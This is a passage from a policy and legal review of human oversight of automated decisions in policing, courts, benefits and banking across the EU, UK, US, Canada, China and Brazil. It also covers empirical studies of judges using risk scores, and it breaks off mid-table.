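The Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

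The division is useful because either side can make oversight impossible. Even a well-trained officer can't properly question a face match if the software hides the other candidates or the deployer allows only ten seconds for each case. But neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a deployer could satisfy the wording with overseers who rarely catch errors.

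As an additional safeguard for biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The recitals in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also set out this requirement. If each reviewer wrongly confirms ten of every 100 false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one false match will pass both reviews. If the same close resemblance fools both reviewers, all ten could. The rule can also cause the police to lose more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects ten of every 100 true matches, the police would lose about 19, compared with ten under a single reviewer.

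The two-person check doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government can therefore remove the check in policing, where a false match may lead to someone's detention. The check is easy to carry out because, under the recitals, the person operating the system can be one of the two people and an automatic log can record both verifications. A police force with time to plan an arrest seems unlikely to need the exception.

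Article 26 places further limits on police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They need approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. They may never base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the search result. This ban also applies to initial identifications, so it covers someone whom the police had no reason to suspect before the match.

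### Banned predictions and a right to reasons

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that relies solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. For example, a police force can't put a man on a watch list because software predicts from his age, address and temperament that he is likely to become a burglar. But it can use software to help assess his part in a burglary if objective facts, such as his fingerprints on the window, already connect him to it.

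The word "solely" causes much the same problem here as in Article 22. A developer could add past arrests or another factual input to a tool that still relies mainly on profiling, and claim that the ban no longer applies. Such a tool would generally be high-risk instead, because the policing entry in Annex III covers predictions not based solely on profiling. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places, unless a police force uses them to profile people. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, Article 5 also prohibits most live biometric identification by police in public places.

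Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap left by the GDPR's right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an official took a meaningful part in the decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

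That would help a benefit claimant whom a caseworker refused after a fraud flag. She could learn that a model had flagged her case, and might then look for a mistake in the data behind the flag. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. But EU or national law can restrict the right, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes, and police are likely to want such restrictions. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that the right will have little practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar one. The GDPR right is usually unavailable for decisions with real human involvement, though, so Article 86 adds more in those cases.

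### When the AI Act's duties begin

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, apart from some additions, but most duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for companies to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, so providers still lack an official standard for human oversight.

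Older systems may have much longer to comply. A private company that starts using a high-risk system before December 2027 comes under the Act's rules for such systems only if someone later makes significant changes to the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A police force or benefit agency could therefore install a system in November 2027 and use it for nearly three years before it had to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another postponement, because the new dates are fixed and no longer depend on when the standards are ready.

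The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave it as 2 August 2026. The July amendments kept that date but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. A claimant who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may be told that the right doesn't yet cover any system, because none legally counts as high-risk.

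### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, these articles have allowed organisations to make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. The government's summary of the Act describes the new framework as more permissive. Organisations no longer need a contract, consent or specific legal authority for these decisions. They must tell people about significant decisions, let them respond and challenge the result, and provide human intervention on request.

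In the EU, an automated refusal that fits none of the exceptions is unlawful from the start, even if the person never complains. In the UK, the same refusal is usually lawful if the organisation had the safeguards in place, and it stands unless the person uses them. The UK's approach works much better for people with the time and confidence to challenge a bank or government department than for claimants who assume the computer must be right.

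Article 22B still limits automated decisions that use sensitive data, much as the old law did. It also bars organisations from making solely automated significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground for processing personal data that the 2025 Act created for purposes such as crime prevention. A bank may use this ground to investigate a suspicious payment, but it needs another ground before its software can freeze the account.

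UK law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This resembles the SCHUFA test, although British courts don't have to follow CJEU rulings from after 2020. The Information Commissioner's Office has proposed criteria for judging a reviewer's involvement, but ministers have more power because they can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. They could use these regulations to stop organisations from relying on rushed reviews or to make those reviews legally sufficient.

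For police, the equivalent rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* cover decisions with an adverse legal or similarly significant adverse effect. Police were previously prohibited from making such decisions automatically without legal authority. The new law allows them to do so unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as a face scan that identifies someone. Police can automate decisions that use sensitive data only with the person's explicit consent or if the law requires or authorises it.

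Police must normally offer the same safeguards as other organisations, but they can omit them if this is necessary to protect an investigation, public security, national security or other people's rights. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For example, a detective might reasonably not want to tell a suspect that software has linked his accounts to a fraud ring, but the later review at least ensures that a person examines the link.

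For the suspect, though, this later review is a poor substitute. The law sets no deadline in hours or days, and the force reviews its own decision without hearing from him. If he has an innocent explanation, such as a brother who shares his address, the reviewing officer may never learn of it. The review can also do little about harm that occurs before it takes place, such as a missed flight or a search of his home. The exemption would be easier to defend if police had to tell him about the decision once secrecy was no longer needed.

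### One match, one flag and one blocked payment

Suppose police run a face search on a still from a doorbell camera, and the software suggests a match with a man's old custody photograph. If a trained operator compares the faces and a detective finds independent evidence before arresting him, the arrest counts as a human decision under both EU and UK data protection law. The man then has none of the special rights against automated decisions, although he can challenge the arrest in the ordinary way. If officers arrest him on the match alone, he can argue that no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. In the EU he could rely on the reasoning in SCHUFA, but that case concerned the GDPR, and a court might not extend it to the police.

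Once the AI Act's duties apply, an EU police force would also need the two-person check, unless the law exempts it. It wouldn't need a judge's approval for the search, because the aim was to identify an unknown burglar. It would still break the Act if it arrested him solely because of the match. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a suspect in the UK depends on police procedure, the law of arrest and general data protection rules.

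Suppose a benefit agency's model flags a claimant's request for an advance, and an employee refuses it. The refusal is probably a human decision if the employee examined the evidence. In the UK, DWP hides the model's score from employees, which also strengthens its legal position, because employees can hardly draw strongly on a score they have never seen.

If software alone imposes the delay, its legal treatment depends on whether the delay is significant. One day probably isn't, but two weeks without money for food could be. An agency that examines only its refusals may therefore overlook the automated decision that does the most harm. In the EU, the same agency would need legislation to authorise a significant automatic delay. Its model would probably count as high-risk from December 2027, or from August 2030 if it was already in use.

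Finally, suppose a bank's software blocks a woman's rent payment without any human involvement. The only doubt is whether the effect on her is significant enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply. They clearly apply if the block puts her home at risk, but a blocked payment for shoes is only a nuisance. An EU bank would have to show that an automatic block was necessary for its contract with her or authorised by law. She could demand an explanation and a review by a person, though laws against money laundering may forbid the bank to reveal its suspicions. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems wouldn't help her because they exclude systems used to detect financial fraud.

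A UK bank could block the payment without meeting either of those conditions, provided it had the safeguards in place and didn't rely on sensitive data or recognised legitimate interests. If the bank had bought the fraud score from another company and nearly always followed it, an EU customer could also demand an explanation from that company. These rights don't guarantee that the rent arrives on time, and whether the customer can recover a late fee or other losses depends partly on separate rules, such as those on product liability.

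## Rules in the United States, Canada, China and international agreements

The United States has no general federal law against solely automated decisions. Instead, different rules from state courts, state legislatures and the White House cover defendants, benefit claimants and bank customers. Canada regulates its federal departments through one directive, while China and Brazil have rules written for their courts. The rules differ on whether a person must make the decision, what that person must be able to do, and who is accountable for the result. Some are binding, such as Wisconsin's limits on how judges use risk scores, but governments can disregard most international principles on AI without breaking any law.

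### Eric Loomis and his risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

A presentence report on Loomis included results from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending from one to ten, and it rated Loomis high risk on all three. The report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk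 tools' results. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the judge violated his right to due process by considering the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected each of his reasons.

1. *Accuracy.* Loomis couldn't test the scores because Northpointe, the developer, kept its method as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record that appeared in the report, such as his 12 arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.
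2. *Individual treatment.* COMPAS compares a defendant with a group. The court agreed that this would raise a constitutional problem if the score decided the sentence, but thought that a score considered along with other factors gave the judge more information about the individual.
3. *Gender.* The tool takes gender into account. The court accepted this because men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women. Loomis had not brought a separate equal protection claim.

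The reply on accuracy addresses only errors in the data. If Loomis had eight arrests rather than the 12 recorded, he could correct the number, but he couldn't find out whether the correction should change his score or whether the program gave arrests far too much weight.

In discussing individual treatment, the court cited a warning from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed man who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if he has never been violent. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

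The court limited how judges may use the scores. Judges can't use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They can use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and set the conditions of that supervision. Even then, the score can't be the deciding factor, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

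These limits are hard to apply together because, for someone in Loomis's position, a finding that he can't safely live in the community amounts to a decision to imprison him. The same score is then both relevant and forbidden. The court relied on the difference between a factor that contributes to a sentence and one that decides it. The sentencing judge had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. But any judge defending a sentence has a reason to say this, and even a sincere judge could be wrong about what influenced him.

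The requirement for independent factors is also easy to meet. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a defendant with a high score usually has a record that the judge can cite as a separate reason. The judge then counts the same arrests twice, once directly and once through the score. In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted more from judges. She wrote that they must set out on the record a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool.

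Every Wisconsin presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use and warn the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk;
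- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its developer built it for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing.

The court expected others to update this list as research progressed. The warnings give a judge reasons to distrust the score but no way to correct it. If she sees an eight for a Black defendant and remembers the warning about minority offenders, she doesn't know whether to treat the score as a seven or a four, or whether it is accurate in his case. She may ignore either the score or the warning.

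The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### A human decision-maker in Virginia

Virginia law requires a human, the judge or other official in charge, to make every decision about pretrial detention, prosecution, guilt, sentencing, probation, parole, supervision and rehabilitation (Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, 2025). The governor approved the bill that created this section, HB 1642, on 2 April 2025 (Virginia General Assembly, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, 2025), and the section was still in the state code in June 2026.

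The section also forbids making any of these decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker", which is a lower standard than requiring the official to make the decision. A parole officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would be involved in some sense, but would hardly have decided anything. A court that enforced the stricter wording could find that she had broken the law, but the section doesn't define either phrase.

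As introduced in the Virginia General Assembly, the bill defined human oversight as a process in which a *qualified* person reviews and approves the tool's output, but legislators removed that definition. The final version doesn't require officials to be trained in the tool, see the evidence behind its output or explain their use of it, so a Virginia judge has fewer duties than a Wisconsin judge who consults COMPAS.

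Defendants can object to a recommendation only in ways the law already allows. The section also leaves out arrests and police investigations, where a false face match first causes harm. In the United States, limits on arrests based on face matches have to come from other sources, such as the lawsuit settlement in which Detroit police accepted some limits.

### Police reports written by software

Some police forces use software that turns body camera recordings into draft reports. Prosecutors and judges rely on police reports when they decide on charges and bail. If a passenger in a stopped car says "that's mine" about a bag of drugs and the software attributes the words to the driver, the wrong person may go to jail. Senator Jesse Arreguín wrote California's law on these reports. In his office's press release, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, he gave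 AI's tendency to invent things as a reason for the law.

California's SB 524, codified as Penal Code section 13663, has applied since January 2026. Police agencies must have a policy requiring any report written wholly or partly by AI to disclose that fact and name the AI program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the software's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage the software drew on.

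The first draft is the most useful of these safeguards because comparing it with the signed report shows what the officer changed. A defence lawyer who finds that the officer corrected six mistakes has some reason to trust the rest. If the signed report matches the draft word for word, including the misattributed remark, the lawyer can ask whether the officer read it. However, the section doesn't require the police to hand over the draft, so the lawyer must obtain it under the ordinary disclosure rules. The record also doesn't have to show how long the officer spent reviewing the draft.

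Utah's law, SB 180, took effect earlier, on 7 May 2025. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a police report or other police record written with the help of generative AI must include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have reviewed it for accuracy. The law covers more kinds of document than California's but doesn't require anyone to keep the draft. A second Utah bill would have made police agencies publish their policies on generative AI. According to *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), on the bill-tracking website FastDemocracy, the state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but it came back from the House in March 2026 without becoming law.

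### Federal agencies after the AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022 the White House published the non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human, where appropriate. In March 2024 President Biden's administration turned parts of it into instructions for federal agencies, including a duty to offer such an opt-out where practicable. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those instructions in January 2025.

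In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the instructions with memorandum M-25-21. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the memorandum merged two categories of risky AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one called high-impact AI. It kept many of the earlier safeguards but dropped the general opt-out.

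AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil liberties or access to government services. As under the EU's AI Act, human oversight doesn't take a system out of the category. OMB presumes that many uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, matching faces, predicting reoffending, detecting fraud against government services and deciding penalties related to benefits.

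An agency that uses such a system must:

- test it before use and monitor it afterwards;
- assess its impact, with comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing it;
- train the staff who act on its output;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

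An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system. An official must also sign the impact assessment to accept the risk, which lets the government identify who accepted it if the system fails. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish the official's name, so a claimant who lost her benefits may never learn it.

An agency could argue, as it might under the AI Act, that its fraud model is used only to choose which claims to investigate and so is not the "principal basis" for a decision. It would have to put this conclusion in writing and publish a summary. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver each year and report it to OMB. Small pilot projects and the intelligence services are exempt from the requirements.

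Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for its 90 high-impact systems in use and stopped using four others. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, which exempted them. The change may well have been right for an office assistant, but it shows that agencies can comply by reclassifying a system. Neither of the State Department's two remaining high-impact entries included information about an appeal process.

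The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which do much of the federal government's policing, had not published updates. Without these updates, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards are in place. Homeland Security's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by searching a database. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, warns that agencies with little money, including those whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to build the same safeguards as richer ones.

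The memorandum doesn't bind state courts, local police or banks. It is a White House instruction to agencies rather than a statute, so people generally can't sue an agency just for breaching it.

### California's privacy rules and fraud checks

Businesses that make automated decisions about Californians must follow separate rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed these rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. People will then be able to find out how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them and, in some cases, opt out of its use.

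The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. They define human involvement unusually clearly. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Merely clicking "confirm" doesn't meet the second requirement, but the definition doesn't cover review time or the reviewer's independence.

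According to The National Law Review, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Another article in The National Law Review says fraud-prevention uses are also exempt from the opt-out, but other lawyers' summaries of the final rules don't list that exception. An exemption makes more sense for an opt-out, which fraudsters would use, than for an appeal by a customer whose account the software wrongly froze.

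The dispute may hardly matter for banks, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal law on financial privacy, which includes much of what a bank holds about its customers. California's law also regulates businesses rather than governments, so it doesn't help people flagged by a benefit agency or the police.

### Canada's four impact levels

In Canada, whether a human must be involved in a decision depends on how much harm the decision could do. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the federal government's Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers produce a score, and its percentage of the maximum determines the system's impact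 level.

| Level | Score | Likely effect | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human makes the final decision |

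At levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where people can intervene, and staff must be trained in the system. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a level IV system. At every level, the department must tell people how to challenge the decision. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program is normally responsible for meeting these duties, and is senior enough to change the system or stop using it.

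This approach lets officials spend their time on the decisions that do the most damage, instead of requiring a human in every case. But a department can lower its system's level by earning at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks, which allows it to deduct 15% from the system's score. A system that scored 55% would drop from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. Some of the points come from steps such as consulting experts and documenting the data, which may prevent errors but don't make a wrong refusal any easier to reverse.

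The directive doesn't bind criminal courts, banks, or provincial and city police.

### Courts in China and Brazil

China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its results only as a reference. Users can choose whether to accept AI's help and can stop using it at any time. The adjudicator bears ultimate responsibility for the judgment.

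Judges may have less freedom to ignore AI in practice. The same opinion encourages courts to use software that warns managers when a judgment departs from the usual pattern. A judge with a good reason to give an unusually light sentence knows that the software may flag it and that she will answer personally if it turns out to be wrong, so the recommended sentence is safer for her. The opinion is a policy document for the courts, not legislation, and a defendant probably could not win an appeal simply by showing that a judge had ignored it.

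Brazil has stricter rules on risk scores. In 2025, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of most Brazilian courts, replaced a narrower 2020 resolution with Resolution 615. The new resolution bans courts from using systems whose results people can't review or change. It also bans them from basing decisions on predictions of crime or reoffending made by systems that assess someone's personality, characteristics or behaviour. Judges may use generative AI to help with their work, but they must check what it produces and remain fully responsible for their decisions.

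A Brazilian judge therefore could not have cited a score like Loomis's as a reason to rule out probation, even if the score came with warnings. Brazil's rule is easier to enforce than Wisconsin's because a court doesn't have to work out how much weight the judge gave the score. But it also gives up any accuracy a good tool could add, and judges who still have to predict reoffending in some cases may do so by intuition.

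### How the national rules compare

| Rule | Must a person decide? | What must the person be able to do? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's Loomis ruling | Yes | Give independent reasons for the sentence | The sentencing judge |
| Virginia's criminal justice statute | Yes | Not specified | The official in charge of the decision |
| California and Utah on police reports | An officer must review the report | Confirm the facts, or check for accuracy | The officer who signs |
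| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not always | Interpret the output and act on it | The agency, with an official who accepts the risk |
| California's privacy rules | No, but human involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Interpret the output, weigh other information and change the result | The business |
| Canada's directive | At levels III and IV | Understand the system, through training | The senior official in charge of the program |
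| China's court opinion | Yes | Decline or stop using AI | The adjudicator |
| Brazil's court resolution | Yes | Review and change the output | The judge |

The rules for courts strictly specify who must decide, but most are vague about what that person needs to do it. California's privacy rules set the clearest test for who counts as a reviewer, but they don't require a reviewer. The court rules also hold the judge responsible, although the judge usually didn't choose the software and can't inspect it. Canada's directive and the American memorandum assign at least part of the responsibility to officials who can do something about a bad system.

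### International agreements

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. States must ensure that people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest decisions it made or substantially influenced, and can complain to a competent authority.

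The treaty's explanatory report gives human review, before or after a decision, as one example of a suitable safeguard, but the treaty doesn't require a human to make any particular decision. Its duties cover public authorities, such as police and benefit agencies, and companies acting for them. For other companies, including most banks, each state can either apply the treaty's main duties or address the risks in another way. A bank customer whose account is frozen could therefore have quite different protection in two countries that have both ratified the treaty.

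UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. It allows people to hand control to AI in limited circumstances but states that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. It also says governments should always be able to attribute legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company, and not to the software. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts advise judges to use AI as an aid, not as a substitute for their own judgment.

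The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and last updated them in 2024. They call for safeguards such as human oversight and for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. Under the principles, organisations are accountable according to their role, so a provider and a deployer could each be responsible for a different part of the same failure.

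The UNESCO and OECD texts are recommendations. They can influence legislation, and a lawyer might cite them to support one reading of an unclear statute. But a claimant whose government ignored them would still need a right under national law, such as a right of appeal, to get her money back.

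## Whether people correct machine errors in courts and policing

Most of these rules leave the final decision to a judge or police officer, on the assumption that this person will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in courts by comparing judges who see a risk score with judges who don't. There is much less research on policing, and most of the evidence about facial recognition searches comes from laboratory experiments, inspections and mistaken arrests.

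*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the court studies and distinguishes three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge who sees its score decides better than one who doesn't. A tool can do well on the first two without improving decisions, because judges may ignore it or override it in the wrong cases.

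In the review, the tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts, such as age and past arrests. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant facts that the tool can't see, such as a defendant's remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the effect of the judge's tiredness. If the judge and the tool use the recorded facts equally well, her predictions are better only when she gains more accuracy from *U* than she loses to *ε*.

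### Volunteers with a risk score

In 2019 Ben Green, the critic of oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would get into trouble. Only some participants saw an algorithm's estimate. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on people working with software, lists three standards that Green and colleagues proposed for such arrangements. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, know how far to trust it and themselves, and use it without racial or gender bias.

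According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the participants met the first standard because those who saw the algorithm's estimate predicted more accurately than those who didn't. They still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so departing from its advice made their predictions less accurate overall. They fell short on the third standard because the advice affected Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high, although it reduced false positives for both groups.

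In a similar experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That could mean they were stubborn or had mostly agreed with the algorithm already.

It is unclear whether people would perform better or worse in court than in these experiments. The participants read short profiles without the police reports and victim statements that can distract a judge. But they never met the defendants, so they had no chance to notice anything the algorithm had missed.

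### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia gave its judges a risk tool in the early 2000s to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentencing before and after the change. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations.

Judges often didn't follow the tool's advice, and its influence faded over time. They tended to be more lenient than it recommended because of a defendant's age, marriage or job, and they gave Black defendants longer sentences than its advice implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the racial pattern may reflect the judges' own bias.

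In the simulation, full compliance led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment but slightly more reoffending. This estimate is tentative because Stevenson and Doleac had to assume that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. If judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score left out, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

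Even with perfect data, it would be hard to say how many of the judges' departures were mistakes, because a sentence is meant to punish as well as to prevent crime. Being 19 raises a defendant's predicted risk, but a judge may reasonably think it makes him less blameworthy.

### Bail judges who override the tool

Bail is easier to study because the law often gives the judge one aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges see a score from one to six for each risk and a recommendation to release or detain. They also see information the tool doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer noted.

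A judge may override the tool because she wants to detain more people in general, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same number.

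Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The tool would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If 11 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides added two cases of misconduct without releasing any more people.

As in the New York bail study, judges had jailed some people the tool would have released, so the researchers used the roughly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Without random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

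On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so only about six beat the tool.

An auditor couldn't have found those six by counting overrides, because both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating factors, a strong one. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they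 jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasised mental health, drug problems and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Because there were so few of these judges, the differences are only clues about what makes a good reviewer.

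The study assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law requires. A judge who quietly released parents so that they could look after their children would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of defendant and misconduct, which makes it less likely that such other aims explain the results, but doesn't rule it out.

### The Dane County trial

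Because the bail study had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, a randomised trial is a useful check on it. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, shortly after the state's supreme court, in the Loomis case, limited the use of risk scores at sentencing. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk of missed court dates and new crime. It also flags a high risk of violence. A local formula turned the results into a recommendation. The court could release someone on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or demand cash bail.

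Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*) gave the PSA risk assessment to the court and both lawyers in a random half of first hearings and withheld it in the rest. The assessment changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, 45% were released on a signature bond with the assessment and 58% without it. Most of the difference came from more frequent use of cash bail of up to $500 when the assessment was provided.

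These changes did not measurably affect later outcomes. Of the people whose hearings included the assessment, 28% were accused of new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

They offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The assessment may have been poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even a judge who made the best possible use of a perfect score could have prevented little misconduct.

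Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, examined whether bail decisions were correct, not only what followed them. They used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the person then got into trouble.

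The court's decisions again hid some of the outcomes, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation gets around this. Suppose that in every 100 cases without the score, 60 people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, compared with 57 in every 100 cases with it. Chance put people in the two groups, so both should contain the same number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The missing three must have received cash bail they didn't need. In general,

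change in false positives = correct releases without the score − correct releases with it.

The researchers can calculate this change without knowing the total number of false positives in either group.

An earlier version of the paper, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, gives the counts behind the comparison.

| Score's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
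|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
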